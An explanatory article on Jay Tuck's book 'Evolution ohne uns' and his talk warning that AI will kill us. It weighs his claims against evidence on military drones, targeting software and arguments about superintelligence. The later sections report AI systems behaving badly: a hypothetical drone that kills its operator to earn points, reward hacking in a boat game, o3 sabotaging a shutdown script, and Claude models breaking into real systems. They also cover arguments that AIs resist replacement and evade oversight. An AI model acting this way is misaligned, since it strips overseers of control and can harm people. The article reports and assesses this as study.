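# Jay Tuck's "Evolution ohne uns" and his warning that artificial intelligence could kill us

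## Jay Tuck, the book, the talk and their German audience

*Evolution ohne uns* (2016), by Jay Tuck and Armin Fuhrer, is a German popular book about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). The title means "evolution without us", and the subtitle means "will artificial intelligence kill us?" Tuck, an American who made his career in German television, also gave the warning in English in a public talk in Hamburg. A film of the talk, "Artificial intelligence: it will kill us", went online in early 2017. Mathematicians and philosophers had already argued for decades about whether machines more capable than people might one day destroy humanity, and Tuck's contribution was to bring the question to a general audience.

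Tuck came to AI as a reporter, not as a researcher. In 1971 he began freelancing in Hamburg for Norddeutscher Rundfunk, one of the regional public broadcasters that together form the ARD network. He worked for the investigative programmes Panorama and Monitor, covered both Gulf Wars as a correspondent, and held a senior post at Tagesthemen, ARD's late-evening news programme. The agencies that sell his lectures describe that post differently. Speakers Associates' *Jay Tuck* lists him as executive producer, AI Speakers Agency's *Jay Tuck* as foreign editor, and Premium Speakers as head of the programme. Only the last would have put him in charge of the whole broadcast.

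Tuck wrote about technology and secrecy long before he wrote about AI. His 1980s book *High-Tech Espionage* covered the Soviet bloc's efforts to obtain Western computers. According to London Speaker Bureau's *Jay Tuck*, the German version, *Die Computer-Spione*, appeared in 1984, and the book was published in fourteen countries. The agency's German fact sheet says, without citing a source, that the Soviet ambassador tried to stop the sequel, *Direktorat T*, and that Foreign Minister Hans-Dietrich Genscher replied that Germany does not ban books.

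The agencies also credit Tuck with "military clearances in eight countries", which sounds like access to state secrets. The German fact sheet lists *militärische Genehmigungen für acht Länder*, military permits for eight countries, which could be just the accreditation that any war correspondent needs. The difference matters because Tuck's authority rests largely on where he has been and whom he has met.

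### The book

Plassen, a publisher in the Bavarian town of Kulmbach, published the book in hardcover. Open Library's entry for *Evolution ohne uns* (2016), which takes its data from Amazon, gives the date as 10 August 2016. The illustrated book has 336 pages. Library cataloguers list Fuhrer as co-author, but the lecture agencies omit this credit. An updated and expanded paperback followed, with an e-book edition dated February 2021.

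The publisher's blurb for that later edition, Tuck's *Evolution ohne uns* (2021), summarizes the argument. People hand over more responsibility every day to intelligent programs, for city planning, energy, the food supply and natural resources. If they then create a machine far more intelligent than themselves, it might treat humans as a disruption to the goals they gave it and act accordingly. After this conditional scenario, the blurb makes an unconditional forecast with a rough time frame: within a few years, AI will control large parts of human life and have the power to destroy us. Because a blurb is meant to sell a book, this shift is weak evidence of how careful the chapters are, but it does show how the publisher wanted buyers to hear the message.

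Tuck presents the book as reporting. The description that accompanies the talk says he did research at American drone bases, the Pentagon, intelligence agencies and AI research institutions. CSA Speakers, another agency, mentions three years of work and interviews with drone pilots, intelligence sources, futurists and Silicon Valley specialists. There is also some support from outside the lecture business. The notes to Awakened Humanity Podcast's *#01 Interview with Jay Tuck* (2018) say he talked to drone pilots in Germany and the United States, though the host presumably got this from Tuck. A photograph published with *Künstliche Intelligenz*, an article in CIO, a German magazine for IT managers, is better evidence. It shows Tuck beside an armed drone at Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico, where the US Air Force trains drone crews, so he did visit a drone base. The photograph is credited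 to Tuck himself, and it doesn't show whom he spoke to there or what they told him.

A reporter invited in by an air force or a laboratory sees what the hosts want to show. In *Smarte Maschinen*, a review of another German book on AI from 2016, Dauscher pointed to the danger of adopting the glossy public image of laboratories and companies somewhat uncritically. This danger applies as much to a frightening book as to a cheerful one, because a weapon that works as advertised makes a better story in either.

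### What AI could do in 2016

In 2016, each AI system was good at one kind of task. The book that Dauscher reviewed, by Ulrich Eberl, surveyed speech recognition, self-driving cars, smart homes and factories, and supercomputers that competed on quiz shows. In March of that year AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one. Most experts had expected this to take years longer. But AlphaGo could only play Go. No program of the time could write a competent essay on request or hold a long conversation about whatever subject the user chose, and ChatGPT was not released until six years later.

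Most of the progress came from machine learning: building software by having it adjust itself to data, so that people do not write every rule by hand. Take a program that must tell photographs of tanks from photographs of lorries. A programmer of the old school would try to state the rules, such as tracks, a turret and a gun barrel, and would soon run into tanks half hidden behind trees. With machine learning, the programmer writes a general formula containing a great many adjustable numbers, often millions, and collects photographs with the right answers attached. The program guesses. A second procedure measures how wrong the guess was, works out for each number whether raising or lowering it would have reduced the error, and moves it a little that way:

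new number = old number − (step size × slope of the error)

The slope here is how much the error grows when that number rises slightly. After repeating this over enough photographs, the program begins to give the right answer for pictures it has never processed.

Two features of the method bear on Tuck's warning. First, the program learns whatever pattern reduces the error, even if its makers intended a different one. If every tank in the collection stands in snow, the program may learn to detect snow instead of tanks. Second, what it learns is stored in millions of numbers that mean nothing individually, so even the people who built the system often cannot say why it gave a particular answer.

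Speakers Associates summarizes all this as "Code writes its own next version", which is misleading for the systems of 2016. People wrote the code, including the procedure for making corrections, and the machine changed only the numbers. Programs that could write useful software came years later. The distinction is easy to miss in a talk, but it matters a good deal to the argument that AI might improve itself beyond human control.

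### The talk

Tuck spoke at TEDxHamburgSalon. TED is an American non-profit organisation that films short talks for a wide public, and it lets local groups run events in the same format under the TEDx label. The local organisers choose the speakers. Premium Speakers and London Speaker Bureau both call his talk a "TED-Talk", a common shorthand that wrongly suggests that TED itself selected him.

IslamiCity's *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a repost of the video, dates the video's online publication to 31 January 2017, nearly six months after the book. The official description of Tuck's talk *Artificial intelligence: it will kill us* is much calmer than its title. It mentions no deaths, and an engineer in 2017 could have agreed with every line. It opens with companies and countries competing to develop and control AI while the technology moves into daily life, and concludes that now is the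 time to consider how and when to use it. According to the description, people would rather work with a self-learning AI than for one. It also raises the issue of whether people will blindly accept AI decisions, since most current systems cannot explain them.

The book's subtitle is a question, which a reader may answer with "perhaps" or "not if we are careful". The talk's title is a flat assertion that AI will kill us. To defend it, a speaker would have to show that people will build machines able to kill everyone, that the machines will do so, and that nobody will prevent it. If any of these is uncertain, "will" should be "could". The organiser, rather than Tuck, may have chosen the title, so it would be unfair to base the whole charge of exaggeration on it.

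Others kept changing the title. In its headline, CIO asks whether AI will kill us "one day". IslamiCity restored the question mark. A Dutch version on Amara, a site where volunteers subtitle videos, is *Wie overleeft AI?* ("Who will survive AI?"). AI Speakers Agency lists the talk as "It Will Kill Us All", which is a stronger claim than the original title.

### Readers, soldiers and viewers

Nearly all the figures for how many people the warning reached come from agencies that earn money when Tuck speaks, and several of their biographies of him are plainly copies of one another. Premium Speakers and London Speaker Bureau share whole sentences, and even the detail that he finished a Siberian ice marathon. A number that four agencies repeat in this way therefore counts as coming from a single source.

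| Claim | Who makes it | Support from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| The book was a bestseller in Germany | The publisher's blurb; several agencies | None: neither publisher nor agencies cite a list, a rank or a sales figure |
| The German defence ministry bought 10,000 copies | Speakers Associates, Premium Speakers, London Speaker Bureau | None: agencies only |
| The talk had 1.5 million views | CSA Speakers | None: agency only |
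| The talk had more than five million views | Speakers Associates, Premium Speakers, London Speaker Bureau | None: agencies only |
| A Chinese edition appeared | Premium Speakers, London Speaker Bureau | Awakened Humanity Podcast announced one in 2018 |

The term "bestseller" is used loosely, but in Germany the usual measure is the weekly list in the news magazine *Der Spiegel*, and publishers tend to mention a place on that list on the book's cover. Speakers Associates calls the book both a "technology bestseller" and a "sustained bestseller" on the same page. The first description could apply to a book that led a small category for a week. The publisher's decision to pay for an updated edition does suggest that the original sold respectably.

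The claim that the defence ministry bought ten thousand copies is the most interesting one, and the one that most needs documentation. That would be about one copy for every eighteen soldiers in the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces. Even at the e-book price of €9.99, the order would have cost almost €100,000, and a ministry keeps records of spending on that scale. Yet the agencies don't give the year, the price or the office that placed the order. The claim could be true. Armed forces do buy books for their officers, and the agencies say that Tuck has lectured at the German army's officers' academy in Hamburg, where someone might well have thought of ordering copies. But Speakers Associates also concludes that the German defence establishment treats his framing as "a serious internal reference". Even a documented bulk order could not establish that, because ministries hand out books for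 discussion and soldiers don't always read them.

The two figures for the talk, 1.5 million and five million views, probably date from different years. CSA Speakers, which gives 1.5 million, calls *Evolution ohne uns* his "current book", so its page must predate the book on modern warfare that London Speaker Bureau dates to 2023. The pages that give five million all mention the later book. Premium Speakers published *Jay Tuck* (2025) in March 2025 and revised it as recently as October 2026. Both figures would fit if the film gained a few million views over those years, as public interest in AI grew rapidly. However, London Speaker Bureau's German sheet says the talk reached over five million views *insgesamt*, "in total", which may mean a sum over several copies of the video. In that case, the original would have fewer views. The repost on IslamiCity had 1,169. Views are also a weak measure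 of persuasion, since they show only that people started the video, not that they finished it or believed it.

More is known about the German audiences at Tuck's talks. The agencies say that private banks, financial institutions, media and medical conferences, police forces and the military book him regularly. Those recommending him include an asset manager, a health insurer, a business club and a club for the technology press. They call him extremely entertaining and report that "Humor did not come up short", and one promises shocking surprises about humanity's chances. Audiences may enjoy a talk about human extinction without absorbing the idea, and nothing in these endorsements suggests that a bank or an insurer changed what it did afterwards.

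People who don't read German or Chinese mostly know Tuck through the talk. Agencies refer to the book in English as *Evolution Without Us*, but Premium Speakers' list of his books gives only the German title.

### Later work

Tuck's lectures since then have been much less gloomy than his most famous title. He speaks of "Saving Lives by the Millions" in medicine, with software that finds early signs of disease in large amounts of patient data. His farming example is LettuceBot, a tractor-drawn machine that examines each plant before spraying, so that healthy plants receive no pesticide. Premium Speakers cites the manufacturer's estimate that dangerous substances could fall to a thousandth of their former level. The lecture on policing covers software that matches a cartridge case to a gun by its microscopic marks, as well as facial recognition. Tuck discusses "the blessings and curses" of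 the tools and notes that German police may not use a program that a journalist used to trace a fugitive.

Tuck's hopeful examples need the same checking as his alarming ones. In the medical lecture, he credits a small Canadian data company with detecting the Covid-19 outbreak four weeks before the World Health Organization (WHO). The company, BlueDot, did warn its clients on 31 December 2019, but the WHO's office in China picked up the first reports on the same day. Four weeks is roughly the gap between BlueDot's alert and the WHO's later declaration of an international emergency, on 30 January 2020. Tuck may tend to exaggerate in his hopeful stories as well as his frightening ones.

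Tuck's next book returned to war. *KI und der moderne Krieg* ("AI and modern war"), published by Econ, draws on reporting from Ukraine and, according to its subtitle, explains how artificial intelligence can defeat the Russian army. Tuck had earlier asked whether AI would kill us, and he now described it as a weapon that the right side should want. The two positions are compatible, because a technology can win a war for its owners and still endanger everyone in the long run, as nuclear weapons have shown. But an army that believes the second book has a strong reason to quickly build the machines Tuck warned about in the first.

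## Tuck's warning about military AI

Tuck introduces the subject of AI in war with drones. CIO captioned its photograph of him at Holloman with the word "Killer-Drohne", which suggests an aircraft that decides on its own to kill. The armed types whose crews trained at Holloman in those years, the MQ-1 Predator and the MQ-9 Reaper, could not do that. A pilot and a sensor operator sat in a cabin on the ground, often thousands of miles away, watched the camera pictures and fired the missile themselves. A photo caption in Undark's *The Military's Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence* notes that the Reaper "can also operate autonomously", but this refers to flying. The autopilot can hold a course or follow a planned route, but it does not choose whom to attack. Scientific American's *Could Drones Make the Decision to Kill on Their Own?*, a blog post about a 2013 talk, said that American drones of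 the day needed a person to decide to fire.

Scholars also placed the change in the future. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare*, published five days before Tuck's talk went online, Cummings (2017) expected that AI could one day enable military robots to carry out missions on their own. Cummings also asked whether anyone should let them do so when lives are at stake.

The official description of Tuck's talk doesn't name a weapon, and the danger it describes, blind acceptance, is subtler than the one in the caption. In a military headquarters, that would mean an officer trusting software that has marked a building on a screen.

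Aerial surveillance was further along than autonomous firing, as the novelist Daniel Suarez argued in the 2013 talk that Scientific American discussed. According to the transcript on Amara, American drones produced 71 hours of video for analysis in 2004 and 300,000 hours in 2011, more than people could review. Two Pentagon programmes, Gorgon Stare and Argus, would then give each aircraft up to 65 separately controlled camera views.

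The figure of 65 matches the Pentagon's specification for Argus, which combined 368 small sensors into one image of 1.8 billion pixels and let users open video windows anywhere in it. At the end of 2010, Air Force testers judged the first version of Gorgon Stare, a camera pod for the Reaper, "not operationally effective", partly because its pictures were too poor for tracking people on foot. The Air Force sent it to Afghanistan anyway and later fielded a better version.

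Suarez's claim that people could not keep up is weaker than it sounds. If each person worked 2,000 hours a year, 150 people could have watched all 300,000 hours once in a year. Proper analysis takes more staff, but a large air force has them. With 65 views from each aircraft, however, the same flying time would need almost 10,000 watchers. The wide-area camera, more than the ordinary drone, made automatic analysis hard to avoid.

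### From image to attack

An air attack goes through five steps, and software has taken over more of some than of others.

| Step | Software in 2016 | Software in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting images | Steadied the camera and joined pictures from several lenses | Also combines drone video, satellite pictures and intercepted signals on one map |
| Detecting objects | Did little outside laboratories; analysts watched the video and typed what they saw | Marks vehicles, launchers and buildings, each with a confidence score |
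| Nominating a target | Stored the files that intelligence staff compiled by hand | Proposes a ranked list with coordinates and a suitable weapon |
| Approving the attack | No part in the decision; a commander decided, often with a lawyer's advice | In US forces a commander still decides, using a file that software has largely prepared |
| Firing | Guided the missile to the spot that the crew had marked | Usually the same, but some drones in Ukraine complete the attack alone |

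The American effort to automate the second step, Project Maven, began in April 2017, after Tuck's book and talk. It grew into the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, which also helps nominate targets. According to the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps' own comparison, about 20 of its soldiers used the system in exercises to match the output of a targeting cell that needed some 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war.

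When software nominates targets faster, more depends on the person who approves them. Suppose that software checks 100,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers, and that it classifies 99 per cent of each kind correctly. It finds 99 launchers but also wrongly marks 999 of the other 99,900 vehicles. Fewer than one in ten of the marked vehicles is a launcher, even though the software is 99 per cent accurate. Armies can reduce the error by checking each marked vehicle with a second sensor. A careful approver will insist on that check, but a hurried one may trust the screen. The blind acceptance mentioned in the description of Tuck's talk can therefore do great harm even when a person approves every attack. Blätter's *Automatisierter Krieg* (2026), an article in a German political monthly, similarly complains that armed forces are letting technology decide how targets are selected, with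 hardly any debate about the ethics or the law.

### Who decides, and the American rule

Discussions of military AI often confuse three levels of human control. In the first, called "human in the loop", a person must approve each attack, as the Reaper's crew did. In the second, often called "human on the loop", the weapon attacks by itself unless a supervisor stops it. In the third, nobody can intervene after launch. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action, so the term covers both the second and the third.

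Such weapons are older than modern machine learning. Since the 1990s Israel has sold the Harpy, a drone that circles over an area and dives at any radar whose signal matches its list. The American Patriot air defence system has an automatic mode in which it fires unless the crew intervenes. Even when the crew must give the order, they may have very little time to question the computer. In the Iraq war of 2003 a Patriot battery's computer classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The decision to fire was formally the crew's, but they had about a minute to make it. They accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen.

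When Tuck wrote his book, the rule for American forces was Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires autonomous weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department must test the weapons under realistic conditions, and senior officials must review most new types twice, before development and before use in the field. Some weapons are exempt from this review, such as supervised weapons that defend a base or a ship against a sudden attack, and the deputy defence secretary can waive it in cases of urgent military need.

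The directive does not require a human in the loop, though many people believe it does. "Appropriate" has no fixed meaning, and a commander who sends a weapon into a defined area for an hour, knowing what it will attack, might comply without approving any individual strike. The directive is also departmental policy, so a defence secretary can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, and it binds no other country.

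The rule's definitions were evidently still in force in July 2026, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, called for an update to them and complained that no one could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The organisation around the rule is changing faster. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone efforts together. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it is to begin work by 1 October 2027. The new command needs legislation, but according to the memo the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. The mission statement Vincent quotes covers speed, scale and cost but does not mention who approves an attack. Despite its name, the command will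 cover unmanned equipment in general, including drones that people steer.

### Ukraine and Iran

It is easy to mistake figures about drone use in Ukraine for figures about autonomous weapons. *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says that Ukraine and Russia have deployed millions of drones and that armed drones are deciding what to strike and when. Common estimates attribute 70 to 80 per cent of the war's casualties to drones. But most of these drones are cheap aircraft that a soldier flies through video goggles, so the figure measures how deadly drones have become and is little evidence of who chose the targets.

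With many newer drones, a human pilot still chooses the target, and the software takes over only for the last few hundred metres. It locks on to the shape of the vehicle the pilot picked on the screen and steers the drone towards it, even if enemy jamming cuts the radio link. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, estimated in 2025 that this raises the success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent.

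*Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026) describes an attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 by a group of Russian drones that was completely beyond its operators' control. The drones' makers had trained them to find fuel canisters, and there were some near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its flight path and exploded beside people running for shelter, killing Tetiana Bubynets, 19, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48. Moffett calls this the first reported case of such weapons being used against civilians, and thinks that treating every fuel canister as a target is probably a war crime. In August the United Nations and the International Committee of the Red Cross warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", the autonomous targeting of people.

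There may well have been earlier cases, because witnesses on the ground can rarely tell whether someone is steering a drone. The Zaporizhzhia drones were looking for objects and killed people by mistake. But they chose their target themselves and nobody could call them back, so in this respect the warning about weapons that select their own targets has come true.

The American campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, was a different case. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said that its forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. In March its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, confirmed that the forces were using AI tools to sift large amounts of data, and said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot. If so, AI sped up target selection under human approval, which did not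 require autonomous weapons. Planners had prepared many of the targets before the war, so the total does not show how many the software proposed or how long people spent on each.

On the first day, human approval did not prevent a missile from striking a girls' school beside a naval base in the town of Minab. The strike killed more than 150 people by Iranian counts, most of them children. According to American press reports, a preliminary military inquiry pointed to outdated target data from a time when the building belonged to the base. That mistake could happen without AI, but an officer who has a long list to approve is less likely to notice that one entry is years old.

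### The drone that "killed" its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London about a simulation in which an AI-controlled drone turned on its own side. *Simulation mit militärischer KI*, a post on the German defence blog Augen geradeaus!, reproduces the organisers' summary. The AI earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, but a human operator had the final say on each attack. When the operator refused, the AI missed out on points, so it killed the operator. After the trainers began to deduct points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used to send the refusals.

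The story spread worldwide within a day. In a report for The War Horse, Stratton and Kehrt write that social media filled with references to Skynet, the murderous military computer of the *Terminator* films. *Der Spiegel* ran the story in Germany, and the blog's author remarked that its only source was the London summary. The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton then said that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," he said, adding that nobody needed to run it to see that this was a "plausible outcome".

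Some simple arithmetic shows why he thought so. Suppose that each destroyed site earns 10 points, that the drone finds 40 sites, and that the operator forbids 10 of the attacks. Obeying earns 300 points. Killing the operator first would free the drone to attack all 40 sites and earn 400, minus whatever the penalty is. The killing pays whenever

points per site × number of forbidden attacks > penalty

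With a penalty of 50 points, the drone still gains 350, while a penalty of 1,000 leaves it with a loss of 600. But destroying the communication tower also brings in 400 points, with no deduction if nobody thought to penalise it. A program that learns by trial and error only needs to stumble on an action that raises the score. It can do this without hating the operator or even having any notion of what an operator is.

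Readers of Augen geradeaus! found the flaw within hours. One asked how a drone that needs permission to fire could fire at the operator, who would never give it. If the drone doesn't need permission, it can ignore the refusal and has no reason to kill anyone. Another reader replied that the designers might have required permission only for attacks on missile sites, so the rule would not cover the tower. Each reader is right about a different design. A lock that blocks every shot until a person releases it is much safer than a deduction of points, because a program can offset lost points by gaining others. But the lock must cover all targets, and the program must not be able to tamper with it.

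The story is not evidence about real drones, because the events in it never happened. But the underlying fault is real. Software can follow a badly chosen score to a result that its makers did not want, and researchers had already documented this in harmless settings. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game in which hitting targets along the course earned points. The program found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there, catching fire and crashing into other boats. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20 per cent more than human players did. A military that tests its weapons properly has a good chance of finding such a fault before anyone gets hurt, but no guarantee.

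### From autonomous weapons to the end of humanity

Weapons that kill without approval are already a grave danger. Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), an interview with the philosopher Robert Sparrow, argues that debates about whether AI will one day kill everyone overlook the people AI weapons are killing now. The two dangers also differ in kind. The drones over Zaporizhzhia had an owner who launched them, carried fuel for one flight, and depended on people to build and load their replacements. To cause human extinction, such weapons would have to keep fighting against the wishes of every government, and either supply themselves or finish the killing before anyone stopped them. Being autonomous does not give a drone these abilities, so Tuck's broader claim needs a separate argument, about AI that improves itself.

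However, rivalry between armies could narrow the gap. In Ukraine, enemy jamming makes a drone useless if it has to wait for human approval, so each side gains by using drones that need none, even if both would prefer that neither did. Humanistische Union's *Künstliche Intelligenz im Dienst des Militärs*, a survey of military AI by a German civil rights group, observes that armed forces adopt new systems as soon as they expect an advantage. Klare (2024), in *Der kriegerische KI-Schwarm*, accepted that drones were still largely under human control, but saw a much greater threat to humanity in swarms that communicate with each other.

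*Killer Robots Are Here*, an older DeepLearning.AI article, warns that systems trained to react quickly will escalate conflicts. One side's software might mistake a patrol for an attack and fire. The other side's software would detect real missiles and answer within seconds, before either government knew what had started the fighting. Something similar happened in the stock market on 6 May 2010, when automatic trading helped to drive American share prices down by about 9 per cent in one afternoon, mostly within minutes. A five-second halt in one key market gave traders' programs time to settle, and prices recovered. Two armies at war have no shared exchange that could impose such a pause.

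Such a chain reaction could start a war that nobody wanted, but it would threaten humanity as a whole only if it led to the use of nuclear weapons or something equally destructive. People have kept false nuclear alarms from escalating before. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had minutes to judge a computer's report of five American missiles, and correctly decided that it was wrong. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement includes no inspections, and it would not stop either country from using AI to produce the warnings on which people would base that decision.

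## The argument that self-improving AI could kill humanity, and the charge of alarmism

Tuck's forecast of extinction concerns a superintelligence, meaning an AI that outperforms people at almost every intellectual task, rather than the drone. The publisher's blurb for the book gives the fullest short version of the argument. The description of the talk adds that most AI systems cannot explain themselves. WVXU's *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Us All, Writer and Speaker Says* (2019), a notice from a Cincinnati public radio station, quotes Tuck's conclusion: "There is no guarantee that we will always be Darwin's Darling." Together, these sources supply four premises.

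1. AI is software that changes itself, in ways its makers do not understand.
2. People are handing it energy, food and finance, and will not be able to take them back.
3. It will become far more intelligent than people.
4. It will treat people as an obstacle to its goals and get rid of them.

If all four are true, evolution continues without us. The blurb describes the handover of responsibility but doesn't explain why people could not reverse it, and it assumes a far superior machine without explaining how anyone would get there from the programs of 2016. The blurb is more careful about the machine's motive than the title of the talk is. It says only that the machine could come to see people as a *Störfaktor*, a disruptive factor, and the machine it describes bears them no grudge.

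### Software that improves itself

In 2016 the claim that AI changes itself was half right, because systems adjusted their own parameters but not their code. Ten years later AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Engineers use a model to write and test software for the next one, but the model still does not rewrite itself as it runs. People decide whether to spend the money and computing power to train the next model.

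Researchers use the term recursive self-improvement for a process in which AI helps build a more capable successor, which then does the same. The British mathematician I. J. Good, a wartime codebreaker, described it in 1965. Next Big Idea Club's *The Intelligence Explosion*, a summary of a recent book on the subject, explains Good's idea as a feedback loop in which a machine as smart as a human builds smarter and smarter versions until people cannot keep up. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it, a condition that popular accounts tend to omit.

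Whether the loop runs away depends on how fast the research gets harder. Suppose that the first successor takes 12 months to build and that each generation does research twice as fast as the one before. If the problems stay equally hard, the next successor takes 6 months, the one after that takes 3, and all the generations together take less than 24 months, however many there are. If each successor is also twice as hard to design, every generation takes 12 months and nothing explodes. In general:

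time for generation *n* = time for the first × (growth in difficulty ÷ growth in research speed)ⁿ⁻¹

The times shrink only if research speed grows faster than difficulty. Writing code is also only part of research. If coding takes 30 per cent of a project's time and AI cuts that to zero, the project still takes 70 per cent as long, because people must still choose what to try and wait for experiments to run on scarce chips.

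Google DeepMind's figures are consistent with this. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reported that the laboratory had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, and the laboratory's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, then called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, in an interview that The News International covered in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

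The two statements can both be true. AI may do much of the work behind each new model without making new models arrive ever faster, and things may also have changed between October and late November. But an explosion requires acceleration, and the October measurements are better evidence about that than a remark in an interview. A picture caption in Smithsonian magazine's *What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Turns On Us?*, published before Tuck's book, predicted that AI would "before long" stop relying on humans for upgrades, but people still supply them.

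Steady progress would also lead to superintelligence, though later than an intelligence explosion would. AI has now solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades, but it still makes mistakes in ordinary office work that a good employee would catch. Of Tuck's four premises, the one about AI surpassing human intelligence has held up best.

### Handing over the controls

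The civilian part of the warning is about dependence on AI. The blurb gives city planning, energy and food as examples, and London Speaker Bureau lists a lecture called "Where Have All the Brokers Gone?", on how AI is replacing people in the stock market. Programs have largely replaced brokers and now carry out most trades in American shares, at a speed that no human could match if they had to take over.

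"We cannot switch it off" can mean that doing so would cost too much or take too long, or that the machine would stop us. On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital started new software after a technician had failed to install it on one of eight servers. That server ran old code and sent a flood of unwanted orders. The staff could have shut the system down at any moment, and nothing in the software resisted them, but they didn't know which part was at fault, and one attempted repair made matters worse. The firm lost more than 400 million dollars in about 45 minutes. Such dependence can do enormous damage, and the problem gets worse as more of the economy relies on programs that few people understand, but it falls well short of extinction, which would require the machine itself to prevent people from regaining control.

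Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes the closest real events. The company had told its Claude models that they were working in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and in four incidents they broke into real outside systems. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to conceal the behaviour.

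These incidents support Tuck on one point, because a barrier that people trusted failed through ordinary human error and capable software got through. But the models were doing the exercise they had been given, not trying to escape or to keep anyone from stopping them. The incidents are therefore little evidence about whether people could switch off a machine that was trying to stay on.

### Why would it kill anyone?

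Tuck's argument needs some further account of motive, because being more intelligent than people does not give a machine a reason to kill them. Intelligence is an ability to reach goals, and a very intelligent machine could in principle have almost any goal, including a harmless one. A chess program, for example, can beat every human alive but has no goal beyond the board.

The best-known attempt to supply one is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals have the same reasons to stay running and to gain resources. The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro set it out in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety, because it could win more games that way, unless its designers took special precautions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed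 the idea in *Superintelligence* (2014).

Suppose an AI's only goal is to prevent power cuts for the next ten years. It estimates a 90 per cent chance of success if it keeps running and 60 per cent if the operators replace it. It therefore has a reason to block the replacement, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving. More computers and power stations would improve its chances further. People use electricity and can switch the AI off, which makes them what the book's blurb calls a *Störfaktor* (disruptive factor).

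The first part of this story has some experimental support. In 2025 the American group Palisade Research gave OpenAI's model o3 a series of maths problems and warned it that the computer would shut down before it had finished. In 7 of 100 runs the model sabotaged the shutdown program, despite being instructed to allow the shutdown. The stakes were trivial, and the most likely cause is training that rewarded finishing tasks. Still, this is roughly the mechanism Omohundro described, in which a machine protects itself so that it can complete its task.

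Designers can also give a machine a reason to leave its off switch alone, as Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues showed in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). Suppose a machine is considering a plan that has an 80 per cent chance of gaining its owners 10 points and a 20 per cent chance of losing them 20. Acting at once is worth 4 points on average. If the machine proposes the plan first and the owners stop it if it is bad, the average rises to 8. A machine that is unsure what its owners want therefore does better by letting them stop it. The result fails if the machine is certain of its goal, or if the owners are poor judges of the plan, which becomes more likely as plans get more complicated. No laboratory has shown that its strongest models reason this way.

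Even a machine that seized control might not kill everyone. The German edition of Bostrom's book, *Superintelligenz*, comes with a comparison between humans and gorillas. Our future would depend on a superintelligence as theirs now depends on us. Gorillas declined largely because people cleared their forests for other purposes and poachers killed them, not because anyone set out to exterminate them. Yet a few hundred thousand remain, and mountain gorillas have been increasing because people protect them. The comparison strongly supports the claim that we could lose control over our own future. It gives weaker support to the claim that we would go extinct, which would depend on how far the machine's goals led it to take the things we live on, and whether anything in those goals made it spare us.

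### "Darwin's Darling"

The book's title and the remark that WVXU quotes suggest another route, in which machines displace people by natural selection. This fits poorly with the blurb's account of machines with preprogrammed goals, which are dangerous because they follow their instructions too literally. Evolved machines would be dangerous because selection had favoured whatever helped them spread, regardless of what their makers intended.

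Dan Hendrycks, an American AI researcher, developed this idea in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection can act on anything, living or not, that varies and passes on traits that affect how many copies survive into the next generation. AI systems differ from one another, developers build new ones from old ones, and companies keep those that perform best. Hendrycks argues that competition will lead firms and armies to prefer systems that act with little supervision, and that some systems will spread by deceiving people or gaining power over them, even if no individual machine plans a takeover.

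Even a small advantage in copying can eventually make systems that evade oversight the majority. If they start as 1 per cent of the total and leave 10 per cent more copies per generation than other systems, they outnumber the others after 49 generations. With a new generation every three months, that would take about twelve years, assuming nobody intervened.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich dispute that assumption in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024). They compare the development of AI to the domestication of wolves, in which people selected for docility. Developers can likewise choose obedient systems and discard aggressive ones, so even fierce market competition need not produce selfish machines. Boudry and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that AI could be a grave danger if it "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

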